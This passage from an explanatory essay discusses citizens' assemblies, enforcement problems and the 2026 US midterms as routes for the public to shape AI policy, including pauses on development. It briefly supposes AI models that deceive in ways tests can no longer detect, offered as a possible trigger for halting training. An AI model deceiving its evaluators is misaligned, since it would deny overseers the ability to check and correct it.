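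Assemblies are also slow. The French citizens' convention on climate took seven long weekends over about nine months, while the waiting period Amodei proposes for a new model is at most three months. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that the public could help set limits in advance through an assembly, and officials could then respond quickly to an emergency within those limits. Members might decide, for example, that companies must stop training if their tests can no longer detect deception. Officials would then only have to judge whether that had happened, though this could be the hardest part. The essay also suggests that assemblies could review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

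Enforcement is the most serious problem. The 2021 climate assembly presented its declaration at a United Nations conference. Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) accepts that the declaration had no effect, but blames the politicians rather than the assembly's members. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without a filter" and then dropped or weakened many of them. The convention's members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

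Ireland did better with a citizens' assembly that recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly had no power of its own, but parliament put the question to a binding referendum, and in 2018 voters ended the ban by 66 percent to 34. Frazier's council would also have some force, because AI companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models under one of three sets of principles chosen by the council. The council would choose how models behave rather than how fast they improve, but a government could also use its contracts to set conditions on the pace of improvement.

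A global assembly has no parliament to do this for it. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, at first for climate. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to build citizens' deliberation into the UN's talks on governing AI, which opened in Geneva in July 2026. This would at least give an assembly an audience of governments, though they could still ignore it.

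### Elections

Voters can already remove politicians, which no assembly can do. AI was a newly prominent issue in the November 2026 midterms, which the Democrats won. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is compatible with the exit poll in which most voters said AI and data centres mattered to their vote, because people can care about an issue and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway. Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. This may mean voters wanted more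 regulation, but the pro-safety groups may also have done well because they backed candidates who were already likely to win in a landslide.

An election combines hundreds of issues into one choice, so a majority can lose on any one of them. Suppose 60 percent of voters want AI to slow down and 40 percent don't, but only 5 percent of the first group would change their vote over it, compared with 10 percent of the second. A candidate who supports a slowdown then gains 3 percent of all votes and loses 4 percent. A referendum avoids this by putting a single question to voters, but the United States has no national referendums, and the question's wording would matter at least as much as it does in a poll.

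Elections still have real effects. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation is much more likely than before, though Trump could still veto it. Some members of Congress want to go further than most voters said they wanted to in September. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027. She has a mandate from her district to argue for that, but not from people in other countries.
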